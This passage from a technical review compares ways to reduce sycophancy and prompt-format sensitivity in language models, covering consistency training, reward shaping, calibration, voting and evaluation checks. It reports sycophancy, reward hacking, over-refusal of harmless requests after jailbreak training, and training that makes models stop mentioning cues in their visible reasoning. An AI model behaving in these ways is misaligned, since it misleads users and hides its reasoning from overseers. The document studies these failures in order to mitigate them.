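The measure also has a weakness, since a model that strongly prefers the stereotype in half the cases and its opposite in the other half would score a perfect 50. RobustDebias was not always the best method on another benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, where a competing worst-group method came closer to 50 for race in BERT. Gandhi and colleagues tested only four BERT-type models and treated gender as binary. They also acknowledge that the standard measures may not capture the true extent of debiasing. It is unknown whether RobustDebias would make a current chat model's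 decisions about people depend less on gender or race.

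## Training a model to answer the same with and without a cue

Most of the training methods so far need the correct answers. Consistency training does not, because it uses the model's own behaviour without a cue as the target. For the cue "I believe the answer is B", the procedure is:

1. Ask the question without the cue and record what the model does. Suppose it answers C.
2. Add the cue. Suppose the model now answers B.
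3. Adjust the weights so that the model's behaviour with the cue moves towards the recorded behaviour.
4. Repeat this for many questions and many wordings of the cue.

The method doesn't require knowing whether C is correct. If C is wrong, the model learns to keep giving it, so the method aims to make answers more consistent rather than more accurate.

### What each method matches

Four methods differ mainly in what they record in step 1. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced, records the text. Let $x$ be the question, $c$ the cue and $y$ a response that the original model gave to $x$ alone. The loss is

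$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)$ is the probability of that response when the cue is present. If the cue has pushed the probability of C down to 20%, the loss is 1.61. Raising it to 90% lowers the loss to 0.11.

Activation consistency training (ACT), from Irpan and colleagues, records the activations. It minimises the average squared distance

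$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\| h_{\theta,t,l}(x, c) - h_{0,t,l}(x)\right\|^2\right]$$

where $h_{\theta,t,l}$ stands for the activations of the model in training at token $t$ and layer $l$, and $h_0$ for those of the original model, which stay fixed. The average covers only the tokens after the cue, because training at every position made the model behave erratically. The idea came from a test on Gemma 2 2B. When Irpan and colleagues overwrote all the prompt's activations with those from the question without the cue, the model resisted a wrong suggestion 86% of the time instead of 49%. ACT tries to build the same effect into the weights, and on this model it reached 64%.

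Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares how each attention head distributes its attention over the question with and without the cue. Its loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, the same measure that PPCL applies to a model's outputs.

Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) uses reinforcement learning and looks only at how often the model gives the suggested answer. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, sample many responses to each question and give response $i$ the reward

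$$r_i = -(p_{\text{cue}} - p_{\text{ref}})(T_i - p_{\text{cue}})$$

$T_i$ is 1 if the response chooses B and 0 otherwise. The share of responses that choose B is $p_{\text{cue}}$ with the cue and $p_{\text{ref}}$ without it. If these shares are 40% and 5%, a response that chooses B gets a reward of −0.21 and any other response gets +0.14. When the shares are equal, every reward is zero.

RMCT does not constrain the model's reasoning, which matters to anyone who reads that reasoning to catch errors. BCT trains the model on responses to questions without a cue, which never mention one, so it also trains the model not to mention cues. Imran and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. Among the answers that a cue still changed, the models mentioned the cue much less often after BCT. RMCT significantly reduced mentions of the trained cue on GPT-OSS-20B,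 but it did not significantly reduce mentions of any type of cue absent from training. RMCT also needed only 64 questions, compared with 2,048 for BCT, but it sampled 256 responses per question.

### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

Irpan and colleagues tested BCT and ACT on a large commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning turned off. In the training prompts, a user expressed a preference for a wrong option. They measured sycophancy on MMLU questions with a wrong suggestion added, and accuracy on MMLU questions without one. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model on responses GPT-3.5 had written for Chua and colleagues' earlier study, and tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the response given without the cue relative to the one given with it.

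| Training | Resisted the wrong suggestion | Accuracy without a suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| BCT | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| ACT | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| DPO | 73.0% | 89.6% |
| GPT-3.5's responses | 81.4% | 66.4% |

BCT's gain is small but larger than the margin of error, while ACT's is within it. The model had little sycophancy to remove. Gemma 3 27B started at 67.8% and reached 79.5% with BCT and 80.1% with ACT, and its accuracy rose slightly with both.

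The last row of the table supports an argument for using the model's own responses. Irpan and colleagues point out that a fixed set of training responses becomes outdated when the developer changes the rules for how a model should respond, or when a newer model is better than the one that wrote the responses. Generating fresh responses with the model being trained avoids both problems.

The evidence is mixed on whether training a model on a weaker model's responses harms it. GPT-3.5 was much weaker than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and training on its responses lowered Gemini's accuracy by 24 points. The same responses lowered Gemma 2 2B's accuracy by eight points, although GPT-3.5 was probably the stronger of those two, so a mismatch in style may also do harm. Gemma 2 27B's accuracy did not fall. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist jailbreaks, its MMLU accuracy was only half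 a point lower with responses from its immediate predecessor than with its own.

In those jailbreak tests, training the model with BCT to ignore a wrapper also made it refuse too many harmless requests. The success rate of one set of attacks fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the share of harmless, suspicious-looking requests that the model answered fell from 98% to 73%.

### Correct cues lose their influence too

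The original tests of these four methods used only cues that named a wrong answer, so a model that ignored every cue would have scored perfectly. Gupta and colleagues tested correct cues as well. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with each method on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. Every training prompt began with a suggested answer, which was correct for 239 questions. The models answered with a single letter, without reasoning. The researchers wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 outcomes they scored matched those predictions.

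All four methods reduced the effect of the trained cue. The table shows the share of questions on which a cue for a wrong option made the models choose that option, counting only questions they answered correctly without a cue. The five other cues include a made-up earlier answer and an argument for the wrong option.

| Training | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, other cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, other cues |
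|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 55% | 56% | 42% |
| BCT | 12% | 42% | 35% | 42% |
| ACT | 24% | 48% | 24% | 33% |
| AttCT | 26% | 49% | 27% | 35% |
| RMCT | 9% | 28% | 4% | 19% |

RMCT looks best throughout, but it made Gemma favour D, which the model chose for 54% of the questions without a cue. A model that favours D will seldom follow a cue for another letter. After correction for this bias, RMCT's advantage over BCT on the other cues nearly disappeared on Gemma but remained clear on Llama.

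After BCT on bare suggestions, both models became easier to sway with an argument for a wrong option, a side effect that BCT's averages don't show. The share of answers that followed such an argument rose from 74% to 82% on Gemma and from 51% to 74% on Llama.

For Gemma, some of BCT's benefit also doesn't depend on having cues in the training prompts. Fine-tuning it on the same responses without cues in the prompts achieved about two thirds of BCT's reduction in following the trained cue. On Llama, this control made the model follow cues slightly more.

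To compare correct and wrong cues fairly, Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong without a cue both before and after training. They suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. The table shows how often the models gave the suggested answer before and after training when the cue came before the options.

| Training | Gemma, correct cue | Gemma, wrong cue | Llama, correct cue | Llama, wrong cue |
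|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Training reduced the influence of correct cues about as much as that of wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but they had predicted that every method would make models follow correct cues less, and this happened in every training run. They also cite a study in which two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, after similar training, agreed less often with users who were right.

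There are two partial exceptions. After RMCT, cues had little influence on Gemma, but correct cues kept more than wrong ones (11% against 4%). When cues were placed after the options, correct cues mostly lost less influence than wrong ones, but most of the methods had little effect on either kind in that position.

Before training (the first figure in each cell), the models followed correct cues only 2 to 10 percentage points more often than wrong ones on the same questions. They could barely tell the two apart, so the training removed a mostly indiscriminate influence rather than good judgement. A user who happens to be right still loses as much as if the models had been using good judgement.

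### Why the training ignores whether a cue is right

The result follows from the objective. Averaged over the original model's responses, the BCT loss for a question $x$ with cue $c$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)\right] = H(\pi_0) + \text{KL}\left(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c)\right)$$

The entropy $H(\pi_0)$ depends only on the original model, so training cannot change it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero only when they match. The loss is therefore lowest when the trained model responds to a prompt with a cue as the original model responded to the same prompt without it, whether or not the cue is right. The same is true of ACT, AttCT and RMCT, which reach their optimum when the activations, attention patterns or rates are the same with and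 without the cue.

Answering the same with and without a hint is the wrong target if hints carry information. In the earlier example of users who are right 60% of the time, a hint for B should raise the probability of B from 30% to 66%, but consistency training would push it back to 30%.

In these training data, though, ignoring the cue was close to the best policy, because the cue was right only about as often as a guess. Even when the cue was right, the training target was the model's own answer, which differed from the cue on 144 of the 239 questions for Gemma and 114 for Llama. Each of those examples trained the model to reject a correct cue.

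Gupta and colleagues tried to improve BCT by changing its training targets, but this mostly weakened the correction as a whole. One version used the answer key to keep the model's correct answers, replace its wrong answers when the cue was right, and drop the remaining questions. Averaged over four cue positions on Gemma, this version reduced the following of correct cues by 24 points instead of 38, but it also reduced the following of wrong cues by less, 23 points instead of 30. Another version shifted the targets towards the cue, as if users were right 80% of the time, and was no more selective. On Llama, neither version clearly reduced the following of wrong cues.

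### Cues after the answer options

The effect of training also depended on the cue's position. The table shows the share of Llama's wrong-cue following that each method removed at four positions. A negative number means that the model followed the cue more after training than before.

| Position of the cue | BCT | ACT | AttCT | RMCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question, as in training | 72% | 93% | 92% | 97% |
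| Just before the options | 46% | 70% | 67% | 92% |
| Just after the options | −15% | 10% | 7% | 75% |
| End of the prompt | −21% | 7% | 5% | 62% |

RMCT on Llama is the clear exception, and its result contradicted the prediction that every method's effect would fall by at least 30 points after the options. RMCT also seemed to remain effective on Gemma, removing 54% just after the options and 38% at the end. Much of that came from the habit of answering D. Under a stricter count that allows for this habit, the figures are 18% and 10%.

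The pattern in ACT and AttCT may arise because a language model processes text from left to right. If the cue comes first, it can affect the processing of every word in the question, and these two methods train that processing to stay unchanged. If the cue comes last, the model has already processed the question without it, so much of the training does not apply.

For BCT, a simple remedy is to vary the cue's position in training, as Chua and colleagues' original recipe does. Gupta and colleagues put every cue first because ACT trains only on the tokens after it. When BCT's training cues appeared at all four positions, the reduction at the end of the prompt rose from 18% to 93% on Gemma, and on Llama the 21% increase became a 55% reduction. However, Llama's reduction at the front fell from 72% to 38%. Correct cues still lost more influence than wrong ones.

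### The same attention heads remain in use

Gupta and colleagues tested whether training removed the mechanism that carries a cue to the answer or only reduced its effect. For each wrong answer that a cue still caused after training, they took the small set of attention heads they had previously identified and reset them to their values without the cue. This patching corrected 60% to 91% of the errors, depending on the model and method, compared with 82% on the original Gemma and 65% on the original Llama. Patching random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Most of the remaining errors came from cues that were not in the training data.

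The trained models differ from the originals mainly in earlier layers, at least for ACT and AttCT. Copying a trained model's attention weights into the original model reproduced 49% to 73% of the corrected answers when the weights came from either of two blocks of layers before these heads, but at most 8% when they came from the layers after them. The pattern was weaker for BCT on Llama, where the later layers reproduced 25%. The test could not locate RMCT's changes, because RMCT also trains other kinds of weights.

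A mechanism that is still present might regain its influence. After brief fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, Llama trained with RMCT followed the cue 19% of the time, up from 4%. But the original Llama's rate also rose, from 56% to 70%, and after allowing for such increases, Gupta and colleagues found no clear relapse specific to consistency training.

### When the model is already sycophantic

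Consistency training copies whatever the model does without the cue, including its faults. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on models they had made sycophantic. They fine-tuned open models on conversations in which a user always proposes the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. The models then tended to confirm wrong proposals too.

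ACT increased sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average and reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT increased it by 10 points, but that increase could be chance, since BCT reduced sycophancy in 7 of 20 runs. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from Irpan and colleagues' results to how the models behaved before training. Ordinary models usually respond without sycophancy when the cue is absent, but these models were often sycophantic even then.

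The risk that consistency training will increase sycophancy is probably smaller for an instruction-tuned assistant. Across the methods that Africa and Mani compared on Llama 3.1, sycophancy rose by about 20 points in the base models and hardly changed in the instruction-tuned ones. Whether the training increases or reduces a fault also depends on the fault. In models trained to exploit flaws in how a task is scored, ACT reduced that behaviour by 55 points and BCT reduced it by 49.

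One of their experiments tested reliance on a spurious feature in the training data rather than a cue from a user. They fine-tuned models on restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambiance correlated with particular ratings, then reversed the correlation in the test. ACT increased reliance on this shortcut by 9.5 points and BCT reduced it by 13.2, but neither effect was consistent enough across runs to rule out chance.

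### The case for optimising consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should nevertheless train for consistency much more widely. Ordinary training scores each response by itself. A response that agrees with the user can look reasonable on its own, and the problem appears only when someone compares it with the response to a user of the opposite opinion. They therefore propose to score related responses together:

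$$\max_\theta\ \left[\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\right]\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is an ordinary training objective for individual responses, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of consistency. The function $\phi$ is 0 if the responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to two related prompts are consistent and −1 if they are not. For sycophancy, the prompts ask the same question but reveal different user preferences, and the responses count as consistent if they mean the same thing. Other choices of $\phi$ cover paraphrases, social bias and logical contradictions, so the same training procedure could address all of these problems.

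Somebody still has to define $\phi$, but Pres and colleagues argue that judging whether two responses agree is easier than writing the right response. They also concede that a model can be consistent in useless ways, which is why the formula includes $\mathcal{L}$. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, for example, RMCT at higher learning rates made Gemma give the same letter for nearly every question, which satisfies a consistency reward.

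Adding $\mathcal{L}$ prevents that collapse, but it does not make a model selective if $\phi$ penalises every change of answer. The framework can also specify how responses should differ, for instance when a new fact contradicts an old belief. In principle, a developer could require an answer to change when a hint comes with good evidence and stay the same otherwise. This would require labelling which hints should affect the answer, and consistency training is attractive largely because it avoids such labels.

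### Making the cue uninformative about reward

Reinforcement learning can use the correct answers instead of the model's own. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, added a claim such as "90% of people choose X" to questions with two options. The claim was right for half of the questions and wrong for the other half, so following it was no better than guessing. Apart from a small bonus for a readable format, the rewards were:

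| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The cue is right | 1 | $-\gamma_2$ |
| The cue is wrong | $1 + \gamma_1$ | $-\gamma_1$ |

Wang and colleagues say that ignoring the cue is the best policy under these rewards. For a model unsure of the answer, this is true only if $\gamma_2 = 2\gamma_1$. Suppose $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are both 0.5 and the two options seem equally likely. Choosing the option the crowd favours earns 0.25 on average, compared with 0.5 for the other option, so the model should go against the crowd.

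The trained models did not become contrarian, but they did not clearly become independent either. On test subjects absent from training, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B with misleading cues rose from 70.1% to 83.3%. Part of that gain probably reflects better answers in general. On 246 validation questions, its accuracy rose from 66.2% to 80.8% even without a cue. A better sign of independence is the gap between accuracy with right cues and with wrong ones:

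| Type of cue | Gap before training | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about the majority (trained) | 8.0 points | 9.6 points |
| Claim about experts or research | 9.0 points | 15.4 points |
| Irrelevant information | 32.9 points | 7.8 points |

Only the gap for irrelevant information clearly shrank, though all three gaps narrowed on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The trained models keep their accuracy when the cue is right, which Gupta and colleagues mention as a possible advantage over consistency training. But a model can't learn when to trust a cue if the cue is right half the time between two options. It would need training examples with reliable and unreliable cues that it can tell apart. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which preference training taught models when to accept persuasion and when to resist it.

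## Choosing between test-time and training-time methods, and checking the result

Most studies compare a correction only with an uncorrected model or with similar methods. Choosing between kinds of method requires results for all of them on the same models and tasks. Seleznyov and colleagues ran such a comparison on eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters and 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. For each task, they measured the spread in accuracy over ten prompt formats. On each model, they counted a method as better than the baseline, a prompt with two solved examples, if it significantly reduced the spread across the 52 tasks.

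The test-time methods included Batch Calibration, which subtracts each label's average score, and averaging the label probabilities over five formats. The training-time method fine-tuned low-rank adapters on up to 1,000 labelled examples per task, with copies of the examples in different formats. The table ranks the methods from 1 (best) to 5 by correctness, not steadiness. The last column shows the ranks when the most common label made up 90% of each task's labels.

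| Method | Models with a smaller spread | Accuracy | Rank | Rank at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two solved examples only | Baseline | Baseline | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Batch Calibration | 6 of 8 | Higher on all 8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Averaging over formats | 4 of 8 | Lower | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Fine-tuning on format variants | 1 of 8 | Highest | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Fine-tuning made the models much more accurate, but it reduced the spread on only one of the eight, increased it on another and made no significant difference on the other six. On every model, adding a penalty for inconsistent outputs, as PPCL does, gave a larger spread and lower accuracy than fine-tuning without it.

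The accuracy comparison gives fine-tuning an advantage, because the adapters learned from hundreds of labelled examples of the test tasks, while the baseline prompt contained only two. It also lacks a model fine-tuned on a single format, so it doesn't show whether the format variants helped.

That gap may explain why Sadrieh and Štefánik judged varied prompts more favourably. They compared training on many templates with training on one, starting from base models, which barely follow instructions. Seleznyov and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, so training had less to fix.

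### When conditions change

When one label made up 90% of the examples, every method did worse. Batch Calibration, which pushes the answers towards equal numbers of each label, did worse than the plain prompt, and the fine-tuned models still did best.

In a second test, the test-time formats combined familiar elements in new ways, such as a separator and a numbering style that had never appeared together in training. This made little difference to the fine-tuned models. Seleznyov and colleagues suggest this is because training had not made them reliably consistent across formats in the first place.

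In the third test, the researchers instead fine-tuned the models on about 50,000 short-answer examples from Open Hermes 2.5, a general collection of synthetic instructions, and tested them on the same 52 tasks. Accuracy was lower than with the prompt containing two solved examples. The researchers note that other data or settings might work better, but the result suggests that the high accuracy in the main test came largely from labelled examples of the right tasks, so a developer without such examples shouldn't expect the same gain.

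GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 varied much less with format, even before correction. DeepSeek V3 was more accurate than GPT-4.1, at 74% against 62% on ten tasks, but also more sensitive to format. Voting over formats cut the spread by at least 44% in nine of the 20 combinations of model and task. Both models are now old, and this part of the study tested only voting as a correction.

All of these tasks have short answers. On a poster about the study, Seleznyov and colleagues also report a test on arithmetic problems that need long solutions. On these problems, one sampling method could be twice as sensitive to format as another, and the better method differed between models. The team therefore recommends trying several sampling settings for each application.

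### Other comparisons

Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, damaged the instruction instead of the format. They added typing errors or replaced words, for example changing "Evaluate the sentiment" to "Estimating the emotion", and tested Llama 3 8B and the smaller Flan-T5 Large on three classification tasks. At test time, they had the model repair the instruction before using it, up to five times in a row, or vote over several repaired versions. At training time, they fine-tuned the model to give damaged and undamaged instructions similar internal representations. They also tried a hybrid, in which a model fine-tuned to repair instructions does so at test time.

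| Method | Accuracy lost to typing errors | Accuracy lost to replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| Vote over repaired versions | 3.7% | 13.0% |
| Repeated repair | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Training for similar representations | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Repair by a fine-tuned model | 3.0% | 7.2% |

Simple repair nearly eliminated the harm from typing errors, but training did slightly better on replaced words. Repair also takes little compute, because all the inputs of a task share one instruction, which the model has to repair only once.

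These figures overstate the problem in everyday use, because Agrawal and colleagues searched for the most damaging edits. The hybrid's lead may also shrink on unfamiliar instructions, because part of its training data came from the same library as the test instructions.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compares two test-time methods for reducing sycophancy by the share of correct answers that models abandon when a user challenges them. With a system prompt telling the model to stay truthful, the share remained above 48%. Adding a vector to the outputs of selected attention heads lowered it to 34.4% and 25.0% in the two cases reported. Because this measure counts only answers that were correct before the challenge, it doesn't show whether models still accept valid corrections. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), an earlier analysis found that steering against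 sycophancy also makes models agree less with users who are right.

On the training side, *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) asked the same questions in four answer formats, including multiple choice and open answers. Training on several formats made GLM4 and Llama 3.1 more consistent, and extra multiple-choice training did not explain the gain. The comparison by Seleznyov and colleagues lacks this kind of control. Despite the gain, larger models still solved many more questions in at least one format than in all four.

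Developers can also combine the two families. Zhou and colleagues predict the shift that a format change causes and subtract it. They found that a low-rank adapter also corrects the problem well if the developer has correct labels for both original and altered prompts. On Qwen-3-8B, adding their subtraction to the adapter sometimes improved the results further.

### Access and cost

Users of a closed model can't apply every test-time method, but they can sometimes train the model. Activation editing works at test time but requires access to the network's internals. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models, though usually without adding a consistency objective.

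Calibration works only with a fixed set of labels, as *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) notes, so it can't be used when the output is a summary or a converted file. Some versions also require a batch of inputs or the model's internal states. Voting doesn't require label probabilities, but for free-form answers it requires a way to decide which answers agree.

Training costs money once, and most test-time methods cost money on every query. If training costs $F$ and the test-time method adds $k$ calls at a price of $c$ each, the costs are equal after

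$$n = \frac{F}{k\,c}$$

queries. Suppose training costs $2,000 and each call costs $0.002. Out-of-context prompting with three samples, when the model also has to guess the stratifying variable, takes ten calls instead of one. The nine extra calls cost $0.018 per query, so the costs are equal after about 111,000 queries. A vote over five formats adds only four calls, and the figure rises to 250,000. Batch Calibration adds almost no computation, so training would never pay for itself through lower running costs.

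The result depends heavily on what counts as the cost of training. Each run by Seleznyov and colleagues took between 1 and 24 hours on a single GPU, which comes to at most $48 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Nine extra calls per query would cost more than that after about 2,700 queries. But labelled examples, staff time and testing can easily cost more than the computation, and a developer who switches to a new base model every six months has to pay for training again with each switch.

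Extra calls also add delay. The three samples in out-of-context prompting can run in parallel, but the guess, the two rewrites and the final answer must run in sequence, so the user waits for about four calls. In a chat, that wait may matter more than the extra two cents.

### Accuracy, transfer and useful evidence

A correction that helps on altered prompts can hurt on ordinary ones, so its value depends on how common each kind is. If it restores a share $g$ of the original accuracy on altered prompts and costs a share $h$ on the others, it raises average accuracy only when altered prompts make up more than

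$$\frac{h}{g+h}$$

of the total. For format changes on Qwen-3-8B, the averages reported by Zhou and colleagues imply a gain of about 17% and a loss of 2.9%, so the threshold is about 15%. For typing errors and stray markup on Llama-3.1-8B, they imply a gain of about 14% and a loss of 16.4%. The correction would then help only if more than half the prompts contained such errors. Zhou and colleagues describe an extra penalty that lets a developer give up some of the gain to protect ordinary prompts.

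The loss of accuracy varies more between individual methods than between test-time and training-time methods as groups. Among test-time methods, the loss ranged from almost nothing with voting to nearly four points with activation editing on one model. When Gupta and colleagues compared four consistency-training methods, accuracy without a cue fell by at most five points on the main test set.

A trained correction often works less well on features that the developer did not foresee. Consistency training transferred only partly to new kinds of cue, and the gap between the best and worst templates remained large after multi-template tuning. Batch Calibration avoids this problem by measuring the bias separately for each prompt, and activation editing transferred from artificial scenarios to real résumés.

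Both test-time and training-time methods can also discard useful evidence, such as a correct hint or a patient's sex. A developer can switch off a test-time method for a question where the feature matters. They can do the same with a low-rank adapter if it stays separate from the model, but not with full fine-tuning unless they keep a copy of the original model.

### What to try first

Anyone correcting a model should first measure its sensitivity with repeated runs, because a recent model may not be sensitive enough to justify a correction. The next steps depend on how much access they have to the model.

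A developer who uses a closed model can proceed in this order:

1. Remove the unwanted feature before the text reaches the model. If the developer's own software writes the prompt, it can use one tested format every time, and a program can delete names that the task does not need.
2. Turn on reasoning, or increase it from the lowest level, and measure again. This sharply reduced the effect of irrelevant text on GPT-5.4.
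3. If users write the instructions themselves, have the model repair unclear ones.
4. For important decisions with short answers, vote over several formats or option orders.
5. If a protected attribute runs through the whole text, try out-of-context prompting. It comes last because of its cost and because the evidence for it comes from older models.

Telling the model to ignore the feature is easy to try at any point, but it can make the bias worse, so the instruction should stay in the prompt only if a test shows that it helps.

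With open weights, the first two steps are the same. For classification, Batch Calibration is the obvious next step if the labels are roughly balanced. If they are not, a small labelled sample can show how common each label is and how strong the correction should be. When race or gender should play no part in a decision about a person, activation editing is a better choice than instructions, since it worked for Karvonen and Marks in settings where instructions failed. Developers should measure the loss of general ability on their own model, because that loss varied so much between the four models Karvonen and Marks edited.

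Developers should start with varied prompts, either shuffled or with one template per batch, and labelled examples from the tasks the model will perform. PPCL and CoIN are worth trying only after that. To reduce sycophancy, the training data should place cues at several positions and include reliable cues that the model can distinguish from unreliable ones. Before using consistency training, developers should check that the model behaves well without a cue, because the training copies that behaviour. It is also worth training a control model on the same data without the correction.

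### Checking the result

A correction can pass the test its developer designed and still fail in use. Each of these checks catches a different failure:

| Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Features absent from development | The correction covers only the cues or wordings the developer had in mind |
| New positions in the prompt | The correction works only where the feature stood in training |
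| Correct as well as wrong cues | The model ignores good evidence too |
| Realistic context | The correction works on a bare test prompt but not in the real application |
| Flips as well as averages | Changes in opposite directions cancel |
| Accuracy on unaltered inputs | The model gives steadier but worse answers |

The first check needs new kinds of cue as well as new questions. Irpan and colleagues trained on questions from three datasets and tested on a fourth, but the cue in both training and testing was a user's preference for a wrong option. Their test therefore shows that the training carries over to new questions, but doesn't show whether it carries over to new kinds of cue. Gupta and colleagues recommend stating whether "held-out" refers to questions or to kinds of cue.

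The effect of a cue's position is easy to test by placing the same cue before the question, before the options, after the options and at the end of the prompt. Most of the four consistency-training methods achieve little when the cue comes after the options, which a test with the cue only at the front would not have shown.

One can test correct cues as Africa and Mani did, by asking questions in three versions: with no answer from the user, with a correct one and with a wrong one. Gupta and colleagues call a correction selective if it lowers the rate at which a model follows wrong cues by at least five percentage points and lowers the rate for correct cues by no more than half as much. Suppose a correction lowers the rate for wrong cues from 50% to 10% and the rate for correct cues from 60% to 45%. The reductions are 40 and 15 points, so the correction is selective. It would not be if the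 rate for correct cues had fallen to 20%. All four consistency-training methods failed this test on both models when Gupta and colleagues combined the results for all positions.

A test of pushback should likewise count both the correct answers that a challenge overturns and the wrong answers that it corrects. It should also use replies of the same length as those in the real application, because *Room to Reconsider* reports that the balance between these two counts depends on how much the model can write before it answers. Even a challenge that contains no information can help a model find its own mistake if the model has room to reason.

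Realistic context means the full system message, the documents that normally accompany a request and the real decision rule. In the hiring study, a company description was enough to bring back a gap that had been near zero. The final tests should also run on the exact version of the model that users will get, and score the full written answers that users will read. Gupta and colleagues found that the answer implied by a model's first token differed from the answer it went on to write for up to a fifth of prompts. Merging low-rank adapters into the model's weights, a common step before release, also changed the results of 48 of their 51 trained versions by more than the tolerance they had set in advance.

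Average scores hide much of the variation between prompts, because the worst template differs from question to question. On some tasks, Sadrieh traced more than 70% of the variation in scores on individual questions to particular combinations of template and question. Switching to a template with a better average score does little to reduce this variation.

Showing that flips are rare takes a fairly large sample. If a test of $n$ independent pairs finds no flips, the true flip rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 pairs with no flips, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the answers vary between repeated runs, the developer has to allow for that noise.

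The accuracy check should include how often the model gives each possible answer, because a model that tends to answer D can appear to resist cues. Accuracy may not drop enough to reveal this tendency if D is often correct. All the checks are also worth repeating after any further training, which can make a model follow cues more often.

### Comparisons nobody seems to have made

No published study appears to compare rewritten inputs with activation editing on the same task. Out-of-context prompting and the hiring edit are both meant to remove the influence of gender, but the experiments used different models, texts and measures. Their results therefore can't show which works better, or whether the edit is worth the extra access it requires.

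There also seems to be no test that compares consistency training with rewriting or voting on the same cues, including correct ones. The evidence is even more limited for current frontier models. In the broadest comparison, voting was the only method tested on large models, which were GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, and the ten tasks all had short answers. It is unknown whether the same ranking of methods would hold for long reports or for agents that take many steps.
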